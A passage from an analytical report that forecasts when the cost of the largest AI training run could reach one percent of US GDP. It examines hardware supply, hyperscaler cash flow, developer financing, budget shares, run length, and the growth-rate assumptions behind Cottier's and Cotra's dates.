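cost of the largest run = industry spending on AI hardware × one developer's share of that spending × the run's share of the developer's budget

The cost is a product of three factors, so its growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) is the sum of theirs. The industry's spending has lately grown by about 70 percent a year, or 0.23 OOM. Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has tripled or quadrupled each year (0.48 to 0.60 OOM), so both have taken a growing share of the industry's hardware. In the updated baseline, the cost of the largest run grows by 0.38 OOM per year, more slowly than either company's budget, which implies that the run's share of the budget is already shrinking by 20 to 40 percent a year in that baseline.

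Growth could slow further if developers shift even more of their budgets away from final training runs, if they run out of hardware to take from other users, or if investors stop funding increases in spending. OpenAI has already begun to shift its budget. Hardware and funding look sufficient for another year or two, but their supply after that is much less certain.

### Room in the world's supply of hardware

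Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that hardware supply could eventually limit how fast OpenAI and Anthropic grow. The two companies probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI hardware at the end of 2025. For now, they can grow faster than total hardware production by renting hardware that would otherwise have gone to other users. Once little of that hardware is left, they can grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity.

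The shares are rough because nobody knows how much hardware is running. Epoch AI counts in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Of these, 16 million were operating if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI was using 1.7 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, which together is 18 percent of 16 million or 24 percent of 12 million.

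Both companies have been growing faster than the total. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch AI's illustration extends these rates from a combined share of 20 percent, so that the share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year:

share after *n* years = 20% × (4/3)^*n*

The share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80 percent within five. It would exceed 100 percent halfway through the sixth year, so the difference in growth rates has to disappear before then.

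To keep quadrupling after that, the two companies would need total supply to quadruple too. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, capital expenditure would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from Epoch AI's figure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, roughly a fifth of US GDP. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

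Progress would continue after the room runs out, because even flat spending adds to the stock of chips for years and newer chips do more per dollar. But the dollar cost of the largest run would lose its fastest source of growth. If a developer's budget then grew at the industry's rate of 70 percent a year and the run's share of that budget stayed constant, the cost would grow by 0.23 OOM per year, close to the 0.2 that Cottier used for his best guess in 2023.

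The date depends heavily on how fast total supply grows and how many developers are competing for it. Epoch AI found that the capacity of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that rate persists, growth in the total stock will approach it. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic's rivals Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) brings the combined share of the world's AI hardware to about 40 percent. The table shows when each group would hold 80 percent of that hardware if its computing power quadrupled every year.

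| Group | Share at end of 2025 | Total supply triples yearly | Total supply grows 2.5-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | late 2030 | late 2028 |
| Five largest developers | 40% | spring 2028 | mid-2027 |

The 2027 date is probably too early, because the five are unlikely to quadruple together. SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Such a deal gives one developer more hardware for a large run without changing the group's share. Since the forecast is about a single run, this consolidation could keep the record training cost growing after the group as a whole can no longer grow.

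On the other hand, 80 percent may be out of reach. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI hardware and use much of it for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. They have little reason to give up profitable uses so that a competitor can train a larger model.

### Who pays for more supply

Most of the money for new hardware comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Until recently they could pay for it from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Free cash flow is what remains of this after capital expenditure.

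Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure grew about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. On those trends, the five companies' combined free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash flow trend earlier moved that date by no more than a quarter or so.

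The third-quarter results fit the forecast, with free cash flow turning negative at two companies earlier than predicted. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the figures.

| Company | When Epoch AI's trends crossed | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
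| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

The four companies together spent $26 billion more than their operations brought in. Some of this gap is temporary. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine during the quarter and built up a stock of its own chips to sell, and Amazon usually collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter. But 王 reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six large hyperscalers to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

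So far the shortfall has not slowed spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which is more a construction problem than a financial one. Companies have also started raising money from investors. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Alphabet sold $85 billion of new shares and Amazon issued bonds.

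But investors have become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent after its results, the largest one-day fall since the company went public. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, thought Meta's earnings looked fairly strong at first glance, but its shares fell too. Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, linked a wider sell-off in early November to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending.

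A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by issuing shares and puts pressure on managers to spend less, though it doesn't reduce the company's cash. If outside funding stopped entirely, capital expenditure would have to fall to the level of cash flow and could then grow only as fast as cash flow. At 23 percent a year, cash flow growth is 0.09 OOM a year, less than half the industry's recent rate.

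Forecasts for 2027 suggest a less abrupt change. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates from contracts and company statements that five hyperscalers will spend $1.09 trillion in 2027, up 44 percent from $755 billion in 2026. 王 reports a higher industry expectation of $1.3 trillion. That would be nearly 80 percent more than the four largest spenders plan to spend in 2026, though the $1.3 trillion may cover more companies. The lower estimate would be a clear slowdown from 2026, when the five companies' spending roughly doubled, while the higher one would continue the longer trend.

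### What the developers can raise

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so they need enough money to pay the rent and must be creditworthy enough to persuade others to build for them. For example, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American data centres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders had since provided for the project.

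The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the chips, and Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres under similar arrangements, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

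Lenders provided the last $4.5 billion of the chip loan without Broadcom's guarantee. They charged 8.5 percent interest on it, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt, which would also be repaid first in a default. Some investors were thus willing to rely on only Anthropic and the resale value of its chips in return for a higher rate.

Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The case supports this for the next few years, especially since lenders arranged much of the debt before Anthropic's revenue took off. It is weaker evidence about a run costing one percent of GDP. At the ratios used above for a four-month run, that would need about $3 trillion of hardware, almost 90 times the chip loan. Broadcom's guarantee on that loan is capped at $29 billion, and it is hard to see which supplier could guarantee a deal almost 90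 times as large.

The study also came out in August, before AI shares fell in the autumn, so Anthropic's stock market listing offers a later test. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November, and the company went public two days later, within weeks of the sell-off. It offered about $81 billion of stock, which the Associated Press (2026) calls the largest offering on record in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That would cover about two years of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter rate. The company already had $131 billion on hand before the listing, by the blogger Mowshowitz's (2026) count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

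OpenAI depends more on continued outside funding. It is on track to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI still raised its long-term compute plan by more than 40 percent between February and July.

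Long contracts make a sudden drop in spending unlikely. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of compute, with some agreements running for up to 20 years. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers have made no similar commitment. If they left, Anthropic would struggle to pay for new hardware, but it could use the idle chips for training. A fall in demand could therefore make the next training run larger and only later shrink the ones after it.

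### The final run's share of the budget

Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. To check whether this was unusual, Denain and Wu compared MiniMax's and Z.ai's R&D compute spending over a year with the estimated training cost of models released one quarter later, since developers pay for training before release.

Final training runs took a minority of R&D compute spending at both MiniMax and Z.ai, even though MiniMax spent only $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. Leaving out MiniMax's Hailuo video models, whose training cost is very uncertain, lowers its share from 22.6 to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. About a tenth is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for the final-run share at all three companies.

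Denain and Wu wondered whether companies behind the frontier spend relatively more on final runs because they can copy what works instead of discovering it themselves. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai doesn't. The study also covers only one period for each company, so it cannot show whether experiments are taking a growing share of R&D.

There is better evidence that serving users is taking a growing share of the budget, at least at OpenAI. Its cloud compute spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). R&D accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total in 2024 but only about half, or roughly $8 billion, in 2025. R&D compute spending therefore grew about 1.6-fold (0.21 OOM), while total spending grew 2.4-fold (0.38 OOM). If final runs remained a tenth of R&D spending, their share of the total fell from 7 to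 5 percent.

Other companies seem to be at different points on the same path. According to Epoch AI, R&D took 95 percent of Z.ai's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 79 percent of MiniMax's in the first three quarters. At Anthropic, which had far more revenue, R&D took about 60 percent in 2025, or $4.1 billion against $2.7 billion for serving users, though the split is uncertain because these figures come from press reports of projections. A company with more paying customers needs more chips to serve them, and growth in its compute budget then overstates growth in its spending on training.

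Within R&D, AI agents are a new source of demand for chips. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. That pace cannot last long, but agents that write code and run experiments could use hardware that would otherwise train the next model.

Money that moves from ordinary training to reinforcement learning still counts towards the cost of the final run if the run includes post-training, as in Denain and Wu's definition. Each operation also costs more in reinforcement learning because utilisation is lower. Under a narrower definition that ends with the main stage of training, the same shift would look like a slowdown.

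None of these shares can keep falling unless the developer gives up on larger models, and a developer can also raise them again. Raising a single run from 5 to 50 percent of the budget would increase its cost tenfold, equivalent to 2.6 years of growth at the baseline rate. A company that believed one very large run would put it ahead of its rivals could therefore set a cost record even if its budget had stopped growing.

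### How long a run can last

Part of the growth in cost has come from training runs getting longer, which has to end at some point. Training time has grown 1.4-fold per year, which accounts for 0.15 of the 0.38 OOM by which cost grows each year in the baseline.

The reason for a limit is that a run which starts later can use more and better hardware. Suppose a developer wants to complete as many operations as possible by a fixed date, and a run keeps the hardware it starts with. If the available computing power grows at a continuous rate *r*, a run of length *L* completes operations in proportion to

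*L* × e^(−*r* × *L*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*r*. If computing power quadruples each year, *r* is 1.39 and the best length is about nine months. If it triples, the best length is eleven months. Better algorithms also favour a later start, which shortens the best length further. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament favoured a stricter limit of a few months.

Grok 4's training run probably took about three months. If run length keeps growing 1.4-fold a year from there, it will reach nine months in the spring of 2028. Growth in the largest run's cost would then fall from 0.38 to about 0.23 OOM per year unless developers compensated with larger clusters.

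This limit on run length would loosen if the other limits took effect. If a developer's spending stopped growing and its computing power rose only with chip improvements of 1.49-fold a year, it would gain much less by waiting to start a run, and the best run length would be two and a half years. Better algorithms and the risk of falling behind competitors would probably still keep runs much shorter than that.

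### Which limit acts first

The first limit to slow growth is the shift of budgets towards serving users. This shift was already under way at OpenAI in 2025, when neither money nor hardware constrained the company much. It may help explain why Grok 4 still held the known record a year after its release, although secrecy is an equally good explanation.

Financing is the next constraint for the hyperscalers, because three of the four largest spenders now invest more than their operations bring in. It would affect the largest run only after a delay, because OpenAI and Anthropic could respond to slower growth in total supply by taking a larger share, as long as they had the money to outbid other users. But they would reach the limit of that share sooner. If capital expenditure grew by only 23 percent a year and chips kept improving at the recent rate, total computing power would eventually grow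 about 1.8-fold a year. If the two companies kept quadrupling their computing power every year, their share of the world's hardware would then rise from a fifth to four-fifths in less than two years.

GPU rental prices are an early sign of which limit is binding. In the spring of 2026, when supply was tight, Epoch AI noted that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent during the year. By the end of the year, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If that persists, buyers' money is becoming scarcer than chips. Falling rents would also lower the dollar cost of a run, even if it used all the computation planned.

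A slowdown before 2028 would therefore most likely come from a change in how developers divide their budgets, or from a collapse in funding worse than the autumn's fall in share prices. From about 2028, limits on hardware and run length become likely enough that a forecaster should not assume growth of 0.38 OOM per year all the way to the threshold.

### Reasons growth may not slow

The strongest evidence for continued growth is that developers' spending has not yet slowed. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending, only $433 million in 2023, is still growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

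The machines for a single run have also kept growing. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Dividing by the 1.49-fold improvement in chips implies that the cost has grown about 2.2-fold a year, or 0.34 OOM. This is close to the baseline, although developers also use these data centres to serve customers.

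Revenue has grown fast enough to pay for much of this. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimate that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. They offer two explanations. Coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness, as ChatGPT did in 2022, in which case growth will slow once most potential users have adopted them. Or each model improvement may open a new market, in which case growth could continue as long as models improve.

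Anthropic's third quarter offers some evidence that growth will slow and some that it will continue. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, a much slower increase than in the second quarter, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss. But if revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, it would still more than quadruple in a year.

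If a run at the threshold takes a tenth of a company's compute budget, the baseline implies a budget of $3 trillion. Anthropic spent about 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter. At that ratio, a $3 trillion budget would require about $5 trillion of revenue, which is about 75 times Anthropic's current rate and about 16 percent of US GDP. Revenue that tripled every year would reach that level in four years. You and Bye note that six years of such growth would bring the two companies' revenue to the size of today's world economy, so either growth slows before then or AI changes the economy profoundly.

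Government money would matter less than it once might have. Berg and Ho imagine a government project that receives the same share of GDP as NASA did at its peak, which would be $244 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest about three times that in 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. A government could still make a difference by concentrating hardware on one training run, since companies have divided theirs among many uses. It might also keep spending when private investors would not, if it saw AI as a matter of national security.

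Faster economic growth could remove the limit. Wachter and Wachter tried to infer companies' growth expectations from their investment. They assumed that the last dollar invested just breaks even, and calculated that the investment planned through 2027 makes sense only if the AI sector becomes about 2.7 times as productive. After including the chance of further jumps, they estimated that AI would add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030 and make up 8 to 39 percent of the economy.

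AI's share of the economy matters more to the forecast than the extra growth. An economy 58 percent larger is only 0.2 orders of magnitude larger, and if the threshold is a share of current GDP, the threshold rises by the same amount. But an AI sector that makes up 39 percent of the economy could plausibly afford a training run costing one percent of GDP.

But these scenarios are weak evidence that investment will continue, because Wachter and Wachter derived them from the investment itself. If companies are spending too much out of fear of falling behind, their accounts would show the same figures even if productivity never rose enough to justify them. Estimates of productivity growth based on the tasks AI can perform are far lower. Wachter and Wachter cite one by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 expected AI to raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. With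 growth that small, the hyperscalers could not earn back what they have already committed, and their spending would have to slow well before a training run cost one percent of GDP.

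## Adjusting the date for slower growth

A forecaster who expects limits on hardware, funding and run length to slow growth has to estimate by how much, and no dataset provides that figure. Ben Cottier estimated it partly by calculation and partly by intuition, which moved his forecast from 2032 to 2040.

### How 2032 became 2040

In his 2023 report for Epoch AI, Cottier looked for the constant growth rate that would best predict the training cost of the first transformative AI system. He first mixed his two historical rates, 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year for all notable systems and 0.2 for large-scale ones. The result was 0.39, which implies that the all-systems rate got about two-thirds of the weight.

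He then worked out when costs would reach the ceiling at that rate, rounding one percent of US GDP to $200 billion and starting from Minerva's cost:

2023 + (11.3 − 6.5) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 2035

Cottier thought the chance that spending on one run could reach $200 billion by 2035 was more than 10 percent but not more than 50 percent. His best guess for the growth rate therefore had to be below 0.4.

Two arguments by other people persuaded Cottier to lower his growth rate of 0.39 OOM per year. Cotra expected spending to double only every two years after 2025, or 0.15 OOM per year. Lohn and Musser thought it implausible that a training run would ever cost as much as the US GDP. Weighing all this by intuition, Cottier cut the 0.39 by 25 percent and rounded to 0.3 for his independent impression. For his all-things-considered view, he deferred more strongly to Cotra, cut the 0.39 by 50 percent and rounded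 to 0.2. He wrote that the size of this cut was entirely intuitive, "rather than a principled calculation".

| View | Growth rate | Starting cost, 2025 | Date from the formula | Published date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent impression | 0.3 OOM per year | $200 million | 2035.2 | 2036 |
| All-things-considered view | 0.2 OOM per year | $380 million | 2038.9 | 2040 |

The published dates are about a year later than the formula gives. Cottier noticed this and suspected that the random sampling in Guesstimate was the cause. A more specific explanation is that the starting costs are probably means, with medians of about $120 million and $240 million. The crossing date depends on the logarithm of the cost, so averaging the dates from many sampled costs gives roughly the date for the median cost, not the mean. Putting the two medians into the formula gives 2036.0 and 2039.9, which match the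 published dates. If this is right, the 2040 forecast effectively starts from a cost of $240 million.

### Two corrections that pull in opposite directions

The date moves from 2032 to 2040 because a higher starting cost makes the crossing earlier, but slower growth delays it by more. Correcting only the starting cost, from $60 million to $380 million in 2025, moves the naive date from 2032.4 to 2030.7. Lowering the growth rate to 0.2 then moves it to 2038.9.

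The size of each effect depends on which adjustment is made first. Applying the slower growth first moves the date from 2032.4 to 2042.9, and the higher starting cost then brings it back to 2038.9. The higher starting cost moves the date 1.7 years earlier when costs grow at 0.49 OOM per year and 4.0 years earlier when they grow at 0.2. In either order, the slower growth shifts the date at least twice as much as the higher starting cost does.

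The cost correction therefore offsets part of the delay from slower growth. The two published dates are eight years apart, but the slowdown Cottier expects would by itself delay the crossing by between eight and ten and a half years. A forecaster who accepts his slowdown but not his doubled costs would expect the crossing in the 2040s.

### Lowering a rate because its date looks too early

Cottier lowered the growth rate because the original rate gave a date he found too early. A lower rate always gives a later date, so the formula's result partly reflected his own judgement about the date.

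Using such a judgement is reasonable because a forecaster may have a better sense of what a company could pay in 2035 than of how fast costs will grow, and the formula can derive either from the other. But the 2040 date is then not evidence that a $233 billion run is unlikely by 2035, because Cottier assumed this to get the date.

Cottier also ran the check from Minerva's uncorrected cost of $3.27 million, and fixing this flaw supports his result. With the corrected costs he used in the final forecast, growth of 0.39 OOM per year leads to a crossing in 2032, which by his own reasoning is even less plausible than 2035. To move the crossing to the start of 2035, the growth rate would have to fall to 0.31 OOM per year starting from $200 million, or 0.28 starting from $380 million, which are cuts of 21 and 29 percent. The 25 percent cut he chose by intuition lies between these, so it is close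 to what his judgement about 2035 required.

The 50 percent cut has no similar support and is based on deference to Cotra. A simple average of Cottier's rate of 0.3 and Cotra's 0.15 is 0.225. Reaching 0.2 requires giving Cotra's rate about two-thirds of the weight.

Lohn and Musser's argument should not have affected the growth rate used in this forecast. Growth must end at some point, as they argue, but it could end after a run's cost reaches one percent of GDP, which is still two orders of magnitude short of all of GDP. For example, if costs grew at 0.39 OOM per year until 2035 and then stopped growing, no run would ever cost close to all of GDP.

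### Counting the slowdown more than once

Cottier's mixture already included the large-scale growth rate of 0.2, which he wrote suggested that the slowdown in spending might be happening sooner than Cotra had expected. He then lowered the mixture's growth rate because Cotra expected a slowdown, so the same slowdown reduced the rate twice.

Cotra also influenced more of Cottier's analysis than the cuts. Cottier judged the 2035 date against Cotra's one percent ceiling, took one of his arguments for the 25 percent cut from Cotra, and deferred to Cotra's view for the 50 percent cut.

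Leaving out the large-scale rate shows how much the possible double counting could delay the forecast date. In the independent impression, cutting 0.49 by a quarter gives 0.37, and the formula then gives 2033.3 instead of 2035.2, about two years earlier. In the all-things-considered view, cutting 0.49 by half gives 0.245, and the formula gives 2036.4 instead of 2038.9, two and a half years earlier.

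Later data happened to remove most of the problem. Cottier and colleagues measured growth of 0.38 OOM per year for top-ten models, which is almost the same as the mixture, so a forecaster who starts from that rate and applies one cut counts the slowdown only once. With a starting cost of $490 million (Grok 4, mid-2025) and a threshold of $305 billion, a 25 percent cut gives spring 2035 and a 50 percent cut gives early 2040. Both dates are within a year of Cottier's published ones.

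Anyone combining several people's forecasts should use the independent impression. Averaging Cottier's 2040 with Cotra's own path would count Cotra's opinion a second time.

### What a constant rate leaves out

Cottier's growth rate of 0.2 OOM per year is an average over the whole forecast. He thought growth would most likely exceed 0.3 OOM per year for some period of two to five years, because investment would speed up once AI had demonstrably affected the economy. He suggested the automation of one percent of all jobs as a rough example of a large enough effect.

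An average growth rate is enough to forecast the crossing date, because the date doesn't depend on how growth varies along the way, but it is a poor guide to the next few years. At 0.2 OOM per year, the record cost doubles every 18 months, while OpenAI's total compute spending is tripling in one year. If the largest run's share of that spending stays roughly steady, a constant 0.2 OOM per year will look far too slow in 2027, even if it turns out to be right for 2039.

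The remaining alternatives start from Grok 4 and use the same $305 billion threshold, so their dates differ only because they assume growth slows in different ways.

### Cotra's path

In Cotra's projection, as Epoch AI summarises it, spending would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years, and finally grow only as fast as GDP. Cotra expected the rapid rise to end at about $1 billion per run because beyond that level even well-resourced laboratories would find it noticeably harder to raise money and justify spending more.

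The published figures are not fully consistent. Doubling every two years from $1 billion in 2025 gives $181 billion in 2040, but Cotra's report projects $100 billion by then. Cottier also found a doubling time of 2.5 years in Cotra's spreadsheet, which would give $64 billion, and thought it might be a later update. The $100 billion figure probably reflects growth that slows before spending reaches the ceiling, since Cottier says GDP becomes the limiting factor around 2035. Without that slowdown, spending that doubles every two years would reach $233 billion in late 2040, almost the same as Cottier's best guess.

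Cotra's and Cottier's dates agree because Cotra's higher starting cost, $1 billion instead of $380 million, offsets its slower growth. Spending that starts at $380 million and doubles every two years reaches one percent of GDP in 2043, later than Cotra's own date. A forecaster who defers to someone else's spending path should therefore use both its starting cost and its growth rate.

If training costs double every two years starting from Grok 4, the most expensive run will reach one percent of GDP in early 2044. But Cotra tied the slowdown to runs reaching $1 billion, and Grok 4 cost only half that. If costs instead grow at the baseline rate until a run costs $1 billion, in spring 2026, and then double every two years, they will reach the threshold in late 2042. Either date is a year or two later if the threshold rises with GDP at Cotra's 3 percent a year.

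### Two phases

Evidence about present constraints suggests a few more years of fast growth followed by something slower. The simplest version has one rate before a switch date and another after it:

crossing date = switch date + (gap − growth before the switch) ÷ later growth rate

Suppose the record cost keeps growing at 0.38 OOM per year until the end of 2028, by which time OpenAI and Anthropic may have little hardware left to take from other users and training runs can hardly get longer. Three and a half years at that rate add 1.33 OOM and bring the cost to about $10.5 billion, which is still 1.46 OOM short of one percent of GDP.

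The date now depends almost entirely on the second rate. If costs grow by 70 percent a year, the most expensive run will cost one percent of GDP in 2035. The largest data-centre companies' capital expenditure has recently grown at that rate, which Epoch AI calls relatively steady. At 44 percent, the growth in spending that Wachter and Wachter estimate for 2027, the date is early 2038. At 20 percent, slightly less than the recent growth in the data-centre companies' operating cash flow, it is 2047.

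The end date of the fast phase matters much more if costs grow slowly afterward. With one more year of fast growth, the most expensive run reaches one percent of GDP eight months sooner if costs then grow by 70 percent a year, but almost four years sooner if they grow by 20 percent. Ending the fast phase a year earlier, at the end of 2027, would move the 2047 date to 2051.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an online forum post, argues for a break of this kind because funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has by then become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, the post argues, repeating this decade's growth in computation for pretraining, the main stage of training, would take until about 2050. It adds that natural text for training will run out around the same time as funding tightens, which would weaken the reason for larger runs just as they became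 harder to fund. Whether AI achieves that commercial success separates the 2035 path from the 2047 one.

### Slower with every tenfold increase

Growth may also slow gradually because bigger projects take longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They prefer to pay for a smaller step, deploy the result, see what it earns and then decide on the next step. Each step needs more construction than the last:

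| Value of a developer's compute | What the next step requires | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | close to zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

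By this estimate, every tenfold increase adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and the value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer lead times to delay this to around 2035. The delay cuts average growth almost in half, from 0.34 to about 0.19 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. With a similar cut to the baseline growth rate of 0.38 OOM per year, the most expensive training run would reach one percent of GDP around 2040.

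That translation is loose because lead times limit a developer's total hardware, and the developer can still devote a larger share of it to one run. Epoch AI thought that raising this share could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two. The evidence so far also weighs against the premise that investors wait for results before paying for the next step, since lenders financed much of Anthropic's hardware before its revenue grew rapidly. The physical part of the argument still holds, because a four-month run at the threshold needs about $3 trillion of hardware, ten times the amount that would already require new chip factories under the estimate.

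### Damped growth

A gradual slowdown has a simple mathematical form, in which the growth rate itself shrinks by a constant percentage each year. If growth starts at *g* OOM per year and decays at a continuous rate *d*, then

growth rate after *t* years = *g* × e^(−*d* × *t*)

Adding up this shrinking rate over time gives the total growth:

total growth after *t* years = (*g* ÷ *d*) × (1 − e^(−*d* × *t*))

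The expression in the last bracket starts at zero and approaches one, so total growth never exceeds *g* ÷ *d*. Costs cross the threshold only if *g* ÷ *d* is larger than the gap. If it is, the time to the crossing is

*t* = −ln(1 − gap × *d* ÷ *g*) ÷ *d*

The growth rate's halving time is easier to think about than *d*, which equals 0.693 divided by the halving time. If the halving time is ten years, *d* is 0.069 and growth falls from 0.38 OOM per year in mid-2025 to 0.19 in mid-2035. Total growth can then reach 5.5 OOM, and the 2.79 OOM from Grok 4 to the threshold take 10.3 years.

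| Growth rate halves every | Most that costs can grow | Cost levels off near | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5.5 OOM | $150 trillion | late 2035 |
| 7 years | 3.8 OOM | $3.4 trillion | 2038 |
| 6 years | 3.3 OOM | $950 billion | late 2041 |
| 5 years | 2.7 OOM | $270 billion | never |

With a halving time of six years, the cost of the most expensive training run reaches one percent of GDP in 2041, but with a halving time below 5.1 years it never does. Nobody could estimate a halving time that precisely, so a forecaster who expects growth to slow at about this rate cannot honestly give a single date.

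The starting growth rate matters as much. If the growth rate halves every five years, costs that start out growing at 0.38 OOM per year never reach one percent of GDP, but they reach it in late 2040 if they start at 0.44 and in 2034 if they start at 0.54. All three rates are defensible readings of the historical data. If the growth rate stays constant, choosing between 0.38 and 0.54 moves the date by about two years.

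Costs take slightly longer to reach a threshold that rises with GDP than a fixed one, because the threshold keeps rising as cost growth slows. If the growth rate of costs halves every ten years and real GDP grows 2 percent a year, the delay is only about six months.

### What forecasters know about damped trends

Statisticians have tested damping on many kinds of data. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, started from Holt's method, a standard technique that estimates the current level and trend of a series, giving more weight to recent observations, and then extends the trend in a straight line. They multiplied the trend by a factor φ for each step into the future:

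forecast for *m* steps ahead = level + trend × (φ + φ² + … + φ^*m*)

The forecast is a straight line when the damping parameter φ is one, and it levels off when φ is between zero and one because each step adds less than the one before. If the forecast is of the logarithm of training costs, a yearly φ of 0.93 halves the growth rate about every ten years, and a φ of 0.87 halves it about every five.

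Gardner and McKenzie tried both methods on 1,001 series, which included company sales, industry sales, economic statistics and population figures. They fitted each method to the earlier part of a series and compared its forecasts with the later observations. The average error was 18.1 percent for the straight line and 16.2 percent for the damped version. Damping reduced the error from 8.7 to 8.3 percent one step ahead and from 24.8 to 21.7 percent 18 steps ahead. Straight-line forecasts tended to overshoot at long range.

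That supports damping in general, but less so for training costs. Among 111 of the series examined more closely, most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. The procedure chose φ from the data and damped the trend in only about a fifth of the yearly series, so its forecasts were about as accurate as the straight line. The improvement came from quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were far more erratic. Training costs resemble the yearly series. They have grown strongly for a decade, and the fitted rate has risen slightly as newer models entered the data. A φ fitted to them would probably be close to one and reproduce the naive date.

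A rival system that damped every series did worse on those with strong trends, where its long-range forecasts fell well below what happened. Gardner and McKenzie called this strategy overly conservative. Imposing a five-year halving time on training costs risks the same mistake.

Later reviews were more favourable to damping as a default. Gardner (2006), in *Exponential smoothing*, reviewed two more decades of research and concluded that it was still difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series. *Why the damped trend works* reports that attempts to pick a separate method for each series had not produced more accurate forecasts. This is compatible with the 1985 result as long as the forecaster estimates φ from the data, because the damped trend then includes the straight line as a special case. The 2006 review also describes a robust method for damping multiplicative trends, in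 which a series, like training costs, grows by a percentage instead of a fixed amount.

None of these tests looked as far ahead as the one percent forecast must. The yearly forecasts in the 1985 study stopped at six years, while the cost of a training run will take at least seven years from Grok 4, and probably more, to reach one percent of GDP. Gardner and McKenzie doubted that any such method was useful in practice beyond about 12 steps. Their results are a good reason to expect a straight line to overshoot, but only weak evidence of how much.

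### Comparing the shapes

The table includes the cost of the largest run at the start of 2030 on each path because forecasters will be able to observe that cost first.

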